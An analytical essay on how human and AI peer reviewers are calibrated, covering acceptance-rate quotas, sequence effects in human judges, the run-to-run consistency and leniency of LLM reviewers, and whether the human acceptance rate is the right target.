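A rating scale that looks like a fixed standard can contain a quota. In 2016, reviewers for NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, used such a scale to score each paper from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity. The guidelines described a 3 as "poster level", meaning the top 30% of submissions, a 4 as the top 3% and a 5 as the top 0.1%. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) compared these percentages with the scores in 13,674 reviews. The ranges below cover the four criteria.

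| Score | Share the guidelines allowed | Share reviewers gave |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 30% | 55–65% |
| 4 or higher | 3% | 10–16% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.4–1.2% |

Shah and colleagues offer two possible explanations: an unusually strong set of submissions, or poorly calibrated reviewers. A strong year could explain the ratings if reviewers were comparing submissions with those from earlier years, but not if "top 30%" refers to that year's submissions, since more than half of them can't be in the top 30%. Reviewers also handled only about four papers each, too few to show where the top 30% begins. The label combined a fixed standard ("poster level") with a relative one, so many reviewers may have applied the fixed standard and ignored the percentage.

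Because the conference accepted 23% of submissions, many authors received good scores but were rejected. Shah and colleagues recommended dropping numbered scales or asking reviewers for rankings, and showing authors where their paper stood relative to the others.

A score defined as "top 50% of accepted papers" is even stranger, because reviewers have to guess which papers the venue will accept, and their scores help determine that. Its meaning also depends on how many papers the venue has room for. If the venue accepts 24% of submissions, the score covers the top 12%. If it accepts 40%, the score covers the top 20%, and a paper ranked 15th out of 100 moves up a grade only because the venue has more room.

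### How people judge a sequence

Even without a quota, people let one decision affect the next. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) tested this on US asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely to come next.

The three settings have different strengths as evidence. Courts assigned asylum cases to judges at random, and judges took them in order of arrival, so a grant shouldn't have made the next case weaker. The loan officers took part in an experiment in which they judged six real past applications per session, in random order. The umpire data cover about 1.5 million pitches at which the batter didn't swing, and cameras recorded where each pitch went, so the correct call is known. A 2015 presentation of the work by Chen and colleagues gives the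 size of the effect in each setting:

| Decision | Circumstances | Change in the chance of another yes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant asylum | After a grant, all cases | −0.5 |
| | After a grant, similar cases on the same day, excluding judges with extreme grant rates | −3.3 |
| | The same, after two grants instead of two denials | −5.5 |
| Approve a loan | After an approval, no reward for accuracy | −8.1 |
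| | After an approval, strong rewards for accuracy | +1.0 (could be chance) |
| Call a strike | After a strike, all pitches | −0.9 |
| | After a strike on the pitch just before, pitch near the edge of the zone | −3.5 |
| | The same, obvious pitch | −0.2 |

The average effects are small, except among loan officers who had no incentive to be accurate. They are larger in close cases. About 30% of asylum applicants were successful, so a drop of five percentage points is serious for them.

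A quota could produce the same pattern, since a judge who aims to grant 30% of cases would become stricter after a run of grants. Chen and colleagues doubt this explanation. None of these decision-makers had a formal quota, though they could have set themselves one. More importantly, someone keeping to a quota would care about the total of recent decisions, not their order. But when the researchers held constant the share of yeses among the previous two to ten decisions, the latest decision still predicted the next one. A quota could explain that only if the decision-makers forgot every decision before the last one.

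In the loan experiment, each session contained four good loans and two bad ones, though the officers didn't know this. If they had worked it out and were keeping count of the loans they had seen, the effect should have been strongest when accuracy paid best, but it was weakest then.

A contrast effect, in which a case looks worse because the one before it was excellent, is harder to exclude. Chen and colleagues found that a stronger previous case didn't make loan officers or asylum judges less likely to approve the next one, after accounting for the previous decision. But the researchers say they can't completely rule out contrast effects.

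Admissions interviewers do seem to follow something closer to a quota. Simonsohn and Gino analysed 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers at an American business school between 2000 and 2009. Interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and scored them from 1 to 5. When the average score of the day's earlier applicants was 0.75 points higher (one standard deviation), the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. To make up for that, an applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard admissions test, or almost two more years of work experience.

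The effect grew as the day went on, as it would if interviewers were trying to end each day with a normal-looking set of scores. A contrast effect should also have shifted the separate ratings for communication, drive, teamwork, accomplishment and interest in the school, but the effect wasn't significant in those ratings. Judging by test scores and experience, weaker applicants didn't tend to follow stronger ones either. Questions have since arisen about data in some of Gino's other papers. Many Co-Authors, a site where collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work with Gino, includes an entry for this paper. The asylum, loan and baseball results don't depend on this paper.

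Balancing scores within a day is rate matching on a tiny pool, which is worse than rate matching on a large one. Suppose a quarter of all applicants are strong and an interviewer sees four a day. Exactly one of the four will be strong on 42% of days, none on 32%, and two or more on 26%, so an interviewer who recommends one person every day will recommend the wrong number on most days. In a random set of 1,000 applicants, the share of strong ones will nearly always be between 22% and 28%, so a target of 25% does much less harm if the population stays the same. However, the population may change, and people also tend to widen a category as its instances become rare.

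### Keeping other papers out of an AI score

AI evaluators have a clear advantage here over human reviewers, who cannot completely forget the last paper they read. If each request to the model contains only the instructions and one paper, the model has no access to the other papers or to its earlier scores, so achieving pool independence and history independence takes almost no extra work.

But the operator can reintroduce a quota through the prompt. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review 24 submissions to ICLR 2027 on the conference's four-point scale, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. In one version of the prompt, Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate roughly the top 30% at 3 or 4. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the papers at 3 or 4, and Claude Opus 5.5 rated 12% that high. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of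 their reviews of the same papers.

A model that sees one paper at a time can't count its acceptances, so it has to guess where the top 30% begins. NIPS gave its reviewers much the same task in 2016. One of the two Claude models set the cutoff too high and the other set it too low, which is another reason to adjust for a target rate after scoring instead of in the prompt.

Separate calls also can't remove what a model learned in training. Guo gave Opus 4.6 a set of ICLR 2026 papers that had already been decided. In 11 reviews, the model stated that it recognized the paper, and all 11 favoured acceptance. Based on its record on comparable papers, about five acceptances would have been expected. Four of the 11 papers had been rejected or withdrawn, so the model wasn't just repeating the conference's decisions. Opus 5.5 showed no such pattern. Whatever the cause, evaluators need a check for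 this because a paper's apparent familiarity isn't one of its merits.

Scoring several papers in one request is a larger risk, because the model reads each paper alongside the others and the scores it has already written. A strong paper could make the next one look weak, an early score could anchor later ones, and a model with a target rate in its prompt could start balancing its scores within the batch, as the interviewers did within a day. Some systems deliberately score papers in groups, for example of five, because comparing them can improve the ordering.

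There is little direct evidence on how much batching changes review scores, but experiments that Guo cites make an effect plausible. They show that an LLM judge's verdict can depend on where an item appears (position bias), and that giving an LLM reviewer a score in advance changes the evidence its review presents.

AI reviewers also influence one another. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) ran panels of up to eight LLMs from different families on 1,404 conference submissions, through independent review, the authors' reply, discussion and a final decision. The reviewers' judgments converged over the process, and their shared errors persisted. Mueller tried six remedies, including instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. The study tested the influence of other reviews of the same paper, so it doesn't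 show how much the other papers in a batch would affect a model's judgment. But it is a reason to doubt that prompting a model to ignore those papers would be enough.

An institution that wants to use batches can measure how batching affects scores. It scores a sample of papers alone, twice, then again in batches with strong papers and with weak ones, in shuffled order. Any systematic shift beyond the normal variation between solo runs comes from the batch. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reports an average cost of 5.8 cents per review, so five rounds on 200 papers would cost about $58 at a similar price.

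### Scoring the same paper twice

Repeatability is harder for an LLM because it normally picks each word at random, weighted by probability. Two runs on the same paper can therefore produce different reviews and scores.

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured how consistently AI reviewers score the same paper in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026). Voss reports in *56.5% Score Drift* (2026) that they collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten runs per paper under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, scores for 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten runs.

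Ten identical scores is a demanding test, though Voss presents the 56.5% as a failure at the most basic task. If every paper were equally prone to vary, a model that gave its usual score 94.4% of the time would produce ten identical scores for only about 56% of papers (0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56). Pairs of runs are easier to interpret. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, two reviews of the same paper gave different ratings 5% of the time with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, and 6% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it was asked only for a rating. With the other models and settings, the ratings differed 10 to 38% of the time.

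Changes of this kind matter only if they move a paper across the threshold. When Guo re-ran four models on the ICLR 2027 sample of up to 24 papers, one paper crossed it for each of the two Claude models, three for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and five for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Human committees are far less consistent on the nearest equivalent of a re-run. In a NeurIPS 2021 experiment described in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. At ICLR 2027, across 36,464 submissions with three reviews, Guo found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. These figures compare different people, whereas a re-run compares a model with itself. Comparing different models is a fairer match, and their ratings in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*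 had rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. An author's luck therefore depends more on which model the venue chose than on the run.

An evaluator can also be repeatable because it hardly distinguishes between papers. The twenty models in Guo's audit gave a middle rating, 2 or 3, in 473 of 475 reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2. Such scores will seldom change on a second run, but they carry almost no information. On decided papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. When the model instead estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, the AUC was 0.66. Finer scores are likely to vary more between runs but can still be the better choice.

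The usual remedy for variation is to average several runs. If the errors in n scores have the same variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the error in the average has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

Averaging eight scores with independent errors (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to an eighth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging cuts it only to 0.39 of the original, about as much as two or three independent scores would. Averaging repeated runs of one model makes its score steadier but doesn't correct the model's consistent errors. Different models also share errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. Mueller found that the scoring errors of LLMs from different families were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and that eight LLMs together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people.

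Even if an evaluator gives the same verdicts every time it runs, those verdicts can change when its operator replaces the model. In Guo's audit, re-running Opus 4.6 moved one of 22 papers across the acceptance threshold. Switching to Opus 5.5, released seven months later, moved 15, all from acceptance to rejection.

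## Whether the human acceptance rate is the right target

Rate matching works with any target, so its users have to justify the one they choose. They usually choose the human acceptance rate, citing the limited number of places, the community's standard, or the prior probability that a paper succeeds. The main argument against this target is that a score should mean the same thing from one year to the next.

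### Limited places

A conference has a limited number of places. If its evaluator recommends more papers than will fit, the conference can't follow them all. The evaluator must therefore be about as selective as the conference.

The first two claims are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Capacity limits how many papers a conference can accept, not the scores it can give, so the conference can judge every paper against a fixed standard and apply the limit at the end. If a good paper is then rejected, its authors learn that the conference was full, which is more useful than an artificially low score.

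NeurIPS (2026) reported accepting 21.5% of workshop proposals for Sydney, 25.4% for Paris and 23.6% for Atlanta. The rates differed because the sites had different numbers of proposals and rooms. The organizers also praised the quality of the proposals and wished they could have accepted many more. An evaluator matched to these rates would have to be harsher on Sydney proposals than on Paris ones, for reasons unrelated to their quality.

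A defender could reply that large conferences don't decide from one sorted list. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 papers and 1,663 area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend decisions. Each handled about 13 papers on average and needed some idea of how selective to be. Keeping standards consistent is hard when thousands of people each apply their own scale, but much easier when a single AI model scores every paper, because the conference can then apply one cutoff to the whole list. The defender could add that scores don't help the conference choose if most papers get the same high score, but that problem calls for finer distinctions between papers rather than lower scores.

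Capacity doesn't explain the usual rate very well either. The 2025 chairs accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, and they concluded that space had played a negligible role. The number of accepted papers has also grown with the number of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions in 2021. In 2025 it accepted 5,290 of 21,575. If it had still accepted only 2,334, its acceptance rate would have fallen to about 11%.

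### The rate as a record of the standard

Another argument for matching the human acceptance rate is that the rate is evidence of a research field's standard. No field has a complete written definition of "good enough", so its experts set the standard through thousands of decisions, which the acceptance rate summarizes. On this view, if experts accept a quarter of papers and an AI accepts two thirds, the AI's standard is too low, and matching the rate corrects it.

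This only works if the rate responds to the quality of submissions. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compiled main-track acceptance rates for 25 conferences, including these five:

| Conference | Mean acceptance rate, 2021–2025 | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 25.5% | 0.5 |
| ACL (computational linguistics) | 21.2% | 0.6 |
| ICLR | 31.2% | 1.3 |
| ICML | 25.2% | 2.8 |
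| AAAI | 20.6% | 3.2 |

The NeurIPS rate hardly moved while submissions more than doubled. Shan and colleagues argue that such stability is an implicit policy choice and that the rate often functions as "an administrative target". (Their main worry is that a fixed rate lets someone raise the odds for a few chosen papers by flooding a conference with bad ones.)

A fixed standard could also produce a steady rate, but only if the mix of good and bad papers stayed the same as new authors and topics arrived. If every submission had an independent 25% chance of qualifying, luck alone would move the rate with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points at these volumes, about as much as the NeurIPS rate varied. Such a stable mix seems unlikely, especially since the rates at ICML and AAAI, which draw on many of the same researchers, varied five or six times as much. Their variation also shows that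 not every conference keeps to a fixed rate.

Some organizers describe the acceptance rate as a target. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* presents the Datasets and Benchmarks track's 25.3% rate in 2024, close to the main track's 25.8%, as a first step towards alignment. The chairs of NeurIPS's first position paper track wanted future tracks to have the resources "to target a higher acceptance rate".

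The main-track chairs would presumably reject the charge. They say they settled borderline cases by seeking consensus between area chairs and their seniors, and that the decisions were consistent with the standards of earlier years. They may well not have aimed for a particular acceptance rate. But they also mention that the rate was on par with previous years, which supports their claim of consistent standards only if the submissions were of similar quality.

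### Two committees reading the same papers

Even an acceptance rate that tracked quality would be a poor record of the standard if the decisions behind it were largely arbitrary. NeurIPS has twice tested how arbitrary its decisions are by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the second, mentioned earlier, as program chairs in 2021.

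| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (including withdrawals) | 101 | 580 |
| Share with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected share if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept | 49% | 51% |

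The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. ICLR seems to be similar. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) split the scores of 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 into paper quality and reviewer noise, then simulated pairs of committees. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The true figure may be higher, since the method understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

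The two committees accepted similar numbers of papers, with one accepting 43 and the other 44 in 2014, and 206 and 195 in 2021. An AI evaluator that matches the human acceptance rate therefore copies the most reproducible part of the human decision, but that rate doesn't show which papers are good.

The best reply is that many of these papers were borderline, so either decision was reasonable. Area chairs had marked some decisions as reversible. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted conflicts involving those decisions as agreement, the rate of conflicting decisions fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. The organizers also asked committee members about the conflicting decisions and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the committee member considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee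 was right. Borderline papers therefore explain perhaps half of the conflicts. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

The committees' errors may also cancel out, so that they accept the wrong papers but the right number of them. The experiments can't establish whether this happens. Suppose that papers are either good or not, and that the two committees have the same error rates and err independently. The 2021 results would then be consistent with 10% of papers being good, if each committee accepted 97% of good papers and 15% of the others. They would be equally consistent with 25% being good (with acceptance rates of 65% and 9%) or 40% (53% and 3%). Any share from about 9% to 46% is possible. We can therefore infer little from a 23% acceptance rate about how many papers deserve acceptance, even when two committees have judged every paper.

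The experiments also don't favour an acceptance rate of about a quarter over a more generous one. If the 2021 committees had also accepted the rejected papers that they marked as possible accepts, the rate would have been 34.4%, and the improvement over random decisions would have stayed at 35%. The choices were more arbitrary when the committees were more selective. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

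### The rate as a prior probability

If a quarter of submissions are accepted, the best estimate of a paper's chances before anyone reads it is 25%. An evaluator has imperfect evidence, so it should combine that evidence with the 25%. Ignoring the 25% is an error called base-rate neglect, and an AI that accepts two thirds of papers may be making it.

The reasoning is sound if the task is to predict the committee's decision, because the human acceptance rate is then the correct prior by definition. If the task is to assess merit, the correct prior is the qualifying share. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 papers at the invented conference meet the standard, but there are only 250 places. The acceptance rate is 25%, but the qualifying share is 40%. A paper with a score of 0.98 has a 52% chance of meeting the standard. An evaluator that used the acceptance rate as its prior would put the chance at 35%,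 because it would count the shortage of places as evidence against the paper.

Many AI evaluators predict acceptance decisions because acceptance is easier to observe than merit, but predicting a decision is not the same as assessing merit. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that novelty and significance have no reliable ground truth when a committee decides. An AI trained on past reviews learns what reviewers said about these qualities, which may have been wrong.

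### Which base rate to use

The argument also assumes that there is one base rate, but every paper belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these groups the reference-class problem. The rates below are invented, and the last column assumes that a score is equally strong evidence in every group.

| Group | Share that qualifies | Chance that a paper scoring 0.98 qualifies |
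|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 25% | 35% |
| Papers in the same field | 15% | 22% |
| Papers from the same university | 40% | 52% |
| Papers by first-time authors | 10% | 15% |

One paper can belong to all four groups, and statistics alone don't settle which group's acceptance rate to use. A narrower group resembles the paper more closely but offers fewer past cases, and the narrowest group contains only the paper itself, so it offers none. A statistical model that uses every available feature at once reduces this trade-off, but someone still has to choose the features.

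In practice, a conference can reasonably use the acceptance rate for the group its decision is about. If it chooses from all submissions by one standard, that group is all submissions. Acceptance rates for individual fields are harder to defend because a low rate may reflect harsher reviewers instead of weaker papers. Using rates for groups of authors also raises an objection about fairness.

### Statistics about a group as evidence about one of its members

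Philosophers of law have long asked whether a court may hold someone liable because of statistics alone. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that a taxi runs a woman off the road at night. Red Cab operates six of the town's ten taxis, and there is no other evidence about which taxi it was. Red Cab is 60% likely to be responsible, but most people think a court shouldn't make it pay. Thomson argues that the evidence lacks the right causal connection to the accident. The taxi's colour would cause a witness to report seeing a red taxi, but the accident didn't cause Red Cab to own six taxis. Similarly, a careful reviewer finds an error in a proof because the error is there, but nothing in the paper causes three quarters of submissions to fail.

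David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher describe the defect differently in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They say statistical evidence is insensitive, meaning it would have been the same if the conclusion had been false. They argue that this matters to the law mainly because of incentives. People have less reason to behave well if a court will punish them based on a statistic that their own conduct hardly affects. Likewise, an author can't change the acceptance rate by writing a better paper.

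Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *"We Are All Different"* (2011) that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available about them, which can include statistics. A conference that rejected a paper unread because most papers are rejected would fail this requirement, but one that read the paper carefully and then took the base rate into account would meet it. His view fits conferences better than courts in one respect, because a court can dismiss a claim when the evidence is too thin, whereas a conference has to accept or reject every paper and would be wrong more often if it ignored the base rate.

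The fairness objection is weak against a single base rate for the whole pool, because that rate doesn't change the ranking and so can't affect who gets in if the conference fills a fixed number of places from the top. The objection is much stronger against separate rates for groups of authors. Suppose 40% of papers from one university qualify and 10% of papers from another do. A paper from the second university then needs a score 1.79 points higher to reach the same probability of qualifying. In the 1,000-paper example, the average good paper scores only 1 point higher than the average bad one. An author from the second university would have to do far better work for the same result, which is the incentive problem Enoch and his co-authors describe. Past rates for groups may also reflect past bias.

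Knowing who wrote a paper could still improve predictions, and Lippert-Rasmussen's account doesn't rule out using that information. But a conference that hides authors' names from its human reviewers has already decided not to use it, so it would be odd to let an AI use it.

### Counting selectivity twice

An institution can also apply a sensible base rate more than once. The evaluator in the 1,000-paper example had a lenient threshold of −0.5. Suppose its operator lowers all scores by 1.48 points, so that only a quarter of papers reach −0.5. The chairs don't know this and also raise the threshold to 0.98 because the conference is selective. A paper now needs an original score of 2.46, and only about 23 papers pass instead of 250.

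The same mistake can happen with probabilities. Suppose the chairs mark down the earlier paper, whose corrected chance of qualifying was 44%, again because "only a quarter of our papers are good enough". They are in effect repeating the correction, which would reduce 44% to 21% without justification.

Selectivity can be counted twice when the cutoff is a fixed score rather than a fixed number of places, and the risk is greatest when different people control the prompt and the cutoff. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested five prompts for AI reviewers, one of which stated the venue's acceptance rate. A chair who sees only the resulting scores can't tell whether the model has already lowered them to account for selectivity. Institutions should therefore record what information the evaluator has about the target rate and adjust for selectivity at only one stage, preferably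 the last.

### Scores that mean the same next year

People such as hiring committees may compare a paper accepted in 2021 with one accepted in 2025. If acceptance only means "top quarter that year", the comparison is unreliable. A fixed standard would keep the meaning of acceptance the same across years, so the evaluator should keep its threshold and let the acceptance rate vary.

One difficulty with a fixed standard is that reviewers learn what a good paper looks like by reading other papers, so someone who learned this in 2017 may have a different idea of it from someone who learned it in 2025. A standard that seems fixed may only reflect the papers a reviewer read years ago, and different reviewers will have read different papers. After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the variation in the 2014 scores to opinions that other reviewers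 didn't share. The scale may also change. Huang notes that ICLR reviewers had ten possible scores from 2017 to 2019, four in 2020, ten again in 2021 and six from 2022 to 2025. A 6 was the second-highest score in 2020 and the third-highest in 2022.

A standard first set by comparing papers with each other can then be held fixed. A conference could choose a set of older papers close to its acceptance threshold and have the evaluator score them again every year. If these anchor papers keep their scores, the evaluator's scale has probably not moved. People would have to agree on where the anchor papers stand, and averaging several reviewers' scores helps with this. If half the variation in one reviewer's scores is shared with other reviewers, the shared portion rises to 75% for the average of three reviewers and 90% for the average of nine. Getting nine reviews for every submission would be impractical,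 but a conference could do it for fifty anchor papers.

A field's standards should sometimes rise, because work that was impressive in 2017 may be routine now. A conference can raise its threshold and announce the change, which is more informative than letting the threshold drift with the number and quality of submissions.

### Whether human judgment should be the reference

The case for the human rate depends partly on human judgment being a good guide to merit. Most studies of AI reviewers assume that it is and measure how closely the AI agrees with people. In Hatzel and colleagues' study of 984 submissions from the main reviewing system for computational linguistics, two human scores for the same paper had a correlation of just 0.31. GPT-5.4, with its best prompt, reached 0.28, but this measure is generous because it compares the model with whichever human score was closest. *How Well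 Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a similar result for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which agrees with a human reviewer about as well as two humans agree with each other.

This is a low standard for human-level performance. If each score is a shared judgment plus individual noise, an evaluator that predicted the shared judgment perfectly would have a correlation of √0.31, or about 0.56, with a single reviewer. The shared judgment could also be wrong. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, but their decisions would still be bad.

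Cortes and Lawrence looked at how the 2014 papers fared over the next seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but good ones poorly. The low correlation among accepted papers probably understates how well reviewers did, because those papers all had fairly high scores and a correlation shrinks when one measure covers a narrow range. Citations are also an imperfect measure of merit. Still, the result gives little reason to trust the fine distinctions that decide which papers are narrowly accepted.

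King and Worthington's October 2026 experiment is the most direct challenge to using human reviewers as the reference. It used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give authors feedback before they submit to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 compared each AI review with the human one twice, with the order reversed the second time. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 pairs, and in the other two its preference depended on the order. Three former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. About 5% of the AI reviews' claims were wrong, compared with 16% of the human reviews' claims.

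Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that an AI chose the criteria for comparing reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. The editors also hadn't read the manuscripts. These points limit how far the result generalizes, but they don't explain it away. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a later check in which GPT-5.5 received the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Erz agrees that LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers.

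When a review by such a model conflicts with a human one, an institution therefore shouldn't assume that the AI is wrong. But the experiment provides no evidence about where to set the acceptance threshold, because RapidPeer tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, and King and Worthington didn't test acceptance decisions. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) concludes that an accountable person should still decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. That is a good argument about responsibility, but it is less convincing as a claim about accuracy, since human reviewers have trouble judging importance.

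*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) had nine open-weight models review papers from a dataset of 28,033. The models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.15 with human scores, but they tracked outcomes after publication, including citations over five years, more closely. One would expect this if the models detected merit that the reviewers missed.

The models' training data could also explain this result. A paper with five years of citations is at least five years old, so the paper and others' praise of it may have been in that data. The comparison also doesn't show that the models predicted impact better than the human reviewers did, since a correlation can exceed 0.15 and still be weak. A fair test would use papers published after the models were trained and wait for citations to accumulate.

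The same models scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than humans did on a ten-point scale. Even if the models ranked papers by later impact better than people could, their raw scores would be too high to use for deciding how many to accept. Matching the human acceptance rate would prevent the excess acceptances, but so would a threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does or on how papers with each score later turned out. An institution that prefers the AI's ranking to its reviewers' has little reason to set its threshold to match their acceptance rate, unless it has no better basis for one.

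## How lenient AI reviewers are and what shifts their scores

Leniency, also called positivity bias, here means scoring or accepting papers more generously than human reviewers did. The nine models that scored papers 3 to 5 points above human reviewers were all open-weight. Some other models are nearly as generous, and several of the newest are stricter than people.

### Average scores

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models rate 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Most models gave higher ratings than people had, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower. Scores are out of ten. Four other studies allow similar comparisons. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) tested GPT-4o. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026)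 compared GPT-5 with models from the Llama and Qwen families, and *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open-weight models that can also read figures.

| Study | Papers | Model | Mean AI score minus mean human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Clear rejects, ICLR 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large | 3.6 to 3.8 |
| | Clear accepts, ICLR 2026 | The same two | 0.2 to 0.4 |
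| *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* | Papers with human scores | Llama and Qwen | 3.6 |
| | The same papers | GPT-5 | 2.5 |
| Li, Xiong and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | Llama-3.3-70B | 1.81 |
| | The same papers | GPT-5.4 | −0.54 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 480 papers, ICLR 2025 | GPT-4o | 1.62 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,441 papers, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 | GPT-5-mini | 1.16 |

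These averages depend heavily on which papers a study used, because leniency is usually greatest for the weakest ones. Human reviewers gave Alharbi's clear rejects an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. The two models, reading only the text, gave all three groups averages between 7.0 and 7.2. The average gap would therefore be about 2 points in a sample with equal numbers of clear rejects and clear accepts, and nearly 3 in a sample with three rejects for every accept, which is closer to what a selective conference receives.

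Li, Xiong and colleagues sampled equal numbers of ICLR 2025 papers from four groups: rejected papers and each of the three tiers of accepted papers. ICLR had therefore accepted three quarters of the sample, so the table probably understates how lenient Llama would be with ordinary submissions.

The same sample may make GPT-5.4 look stricter than it is. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 papers on matched topics. A third of the papers were rejects, a third were posters (the ordinary rank of accepted paper) and a third were orals (the top rank). The median scores were:

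| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't differ significantly from people on rejected papers or posters, but they scored orals lower than people did. Gemini scored every group higher. The two highest ranks made up half of Li, Xiong and colleagues' ICLR 2025 sample, so GPT-5.4's scores may have averaged below people's there mostly because of the best papers. In an ordinary pool, the average difference might be close to zero.

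### Narrow ranges

Human reviewers in this comparison used the whole scale from 0 to 10, while none of the three models gave a 0 or a 10. None of the models gave orals significantly higher scores than posters. They may partly be failing to recognize the best work, but luck also contributes. A conference chooses its orals partly because their reviewers were enthusiastic, and a second set of human reviewers would on average be less enthusiastic. For example, the two NeurIPS 2021 committees agreed on very few top papers.

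The same effect makes AI reviewers look more lenient towards weak papers than they are, because some papers with low human scores drew harsh reviewers. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's scores were 2.48 points above the human average for ICLR papers that humans gave 3.5, and 0.34 points below it for those that humans gave 7.5. Luck could explain some of the difference between those two gaps, but not why GPT-5-mini's average over all 1,441 papers was 1.16 points higher than the human one.

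Sharma and colleagues dealt with the problem by sorting papers by quality using one randomly chosen human review, which they left out of the comparison. GPT-4o still gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 in every quality group, so the problem doesn't explain its narrow range of scores.

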